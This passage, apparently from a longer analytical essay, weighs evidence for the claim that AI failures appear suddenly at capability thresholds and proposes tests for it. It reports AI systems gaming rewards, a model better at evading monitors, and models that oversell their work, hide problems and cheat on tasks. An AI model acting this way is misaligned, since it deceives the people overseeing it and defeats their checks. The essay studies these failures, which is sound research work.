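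Yudkowsky did not date his predictions about edge-case failures. His 2003 warning about Hibbard's AI and the stories on Arbital give an order of events, but not how capable the AI must be at each step.

Supporters sometimes credit MIRI with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their reward. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that engineers had described this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004 another team rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track. It drove back and forth along a straight stretch, which earned as much reward as completing the circuit. Both systems were very weak by present standards, so they also show that some edge-case failures appear even in weak optimizers.

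MIRI's *The Problem*, from 2025, contains a more useful forecast. MIRI expected AI to become better at deception as it became more generally capable, and to appear more goal-oriented as it got better at long tasks. The forecast about deception looks right in direction so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. But many people who expect alignment to go well would also have predicted that more capable models would be better at this. The result confirms that the ability is growing, but it is little evidence of whether models have bad goals to conceal.

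Barnett's prediction about models' willingness to accept correction is one of the more precise forecasts from opponents of the threshold argument. To match it, the argument's supporters would need to name a failure, estimate how capable a system must be to show it, and explain why weaker systems would not.

### Observations that should change minds

Researchers could test the stronger version of the threshold claim by counting how many failures arrive without warning. Whenever a new model showed a new exploit, they would look for any trace of it in 100,000 runs of an older model with the same tools and similar training. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the older model's rate of that exploit was below about 3 in 100,000. If 15 out of 20 new exploits left no trace in older models, that would strongly support the threshold claim. If only one did, people could rely much more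 on early warnings.

Other observations would also favor one side, especially if both sides agreed on them beforehand.

| Observation | Effect on the threshold claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models exploit proxies steadily less as their search power grows, even when they don't recognize a test | Weakens it | Some newer models cheat less, but part of the decline may depend on recognizing tests |
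| Patches made for weak systems still hold after large gains in capability | Weakens it | In Go, newly trained attackers often beat the patched program |
| Weaker models show milder forms of most new failures | Weakens it | In one programming experiment, even the smallest model hacked in 8% of its programs |
| Somebody correctly forecasts a new failure and the capability at which it starts | Strengthens it, if weaker systems show no sign of the failure | No clear case |
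| Models that learned to avoid side effects with one set of tools cause them with new tools, and stronger models do so more often | Strengthens it | Nobody has settled this for general-purpose agents |

People should be careful about which failures they count. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, hide problems and cheat, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check automatically. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* treats many of these as failures of ability that should disappear as models get better at judging whether they have finished a task. To compare the two views, researchers would have to make the tasks harder as the models improved, since a model may stop cheating on last year's tasks only because they have become easy for it.

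Even then, a decline in today's failures would not settle the question. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, the Redwood post's writer also expects developers to solve the current failures soon, but not the future ones. Checking whether each new generation of models has serious failures that the previous one never showed would be more informative.

Supporters could commit themselves by giving a probability. Suppose they said that each generation had a 20% chance of showing a serious failure with no earlier trace, while critics said this would never happen. If five generations passed without such a failure, someone who started with even odds between the two views should lower their confidence in the supporters' view to about 25%. Supporters could still expect a failure in a later generation, but these five would count as evidence against their view.

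### How to judge the test

The omnipotence test does not need the threshold claim to be proved. It can be worth following if it lowers the probability of a failure by Δ, the failure would cost L, the test costs c, and

Δ × L > c.

Suppose applying the test to a project costs $20 million and a failure would cost $1 billion. The test is worth the money if it lowers the risk of failure by three percentage points, which saves $30 million on average, but not if it lowers the risk by only one point, which saves $10 million.

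This reasoning fails if L is the loss of all human life, because almost any Δ above zero would then seem to justify any cost, and no evidence could count against the rule. Danaher's question about how probable a scenario must be therefore applies to the test as well. The test's supporters need some reason to think that Δ is more than infinitesimal. For extreme failures, that reason comes mainly from the threshold argument, so the rule needs the argument to have some support, even if a lot of doubt about it remains.

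Ordinary accidents could provide some evidence. Researchers could collect design documents from before known accidents, mix them with documents for systems that never failed, and ask reviewers to apply the test without knowing which were which. For Ariane 5, reviewers would flag three unprotected variables, one of which led to the loss of the rocket. The other two would count as false alarms, and protecting them would have used some of the computer's limited capacity. A reviewer of Anthropic's 2026 security exercises would flag the assumption that the models had no internet access, which turned out to be false.

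Researchers should check whether the particular assumptions that reviewers flagged were the ones that later broke. This would be more informative than the overall pass or fail verdict. If a hundred designs all failed the test and five later caused accidents, the verdict would not have helped anyone identify those five. A good record of flagging the right assumptions would show that the test finds real weaknesses in ordinary engineering, but designers would still have to judge how far that record applies to an AI much stronger than any in the sample.
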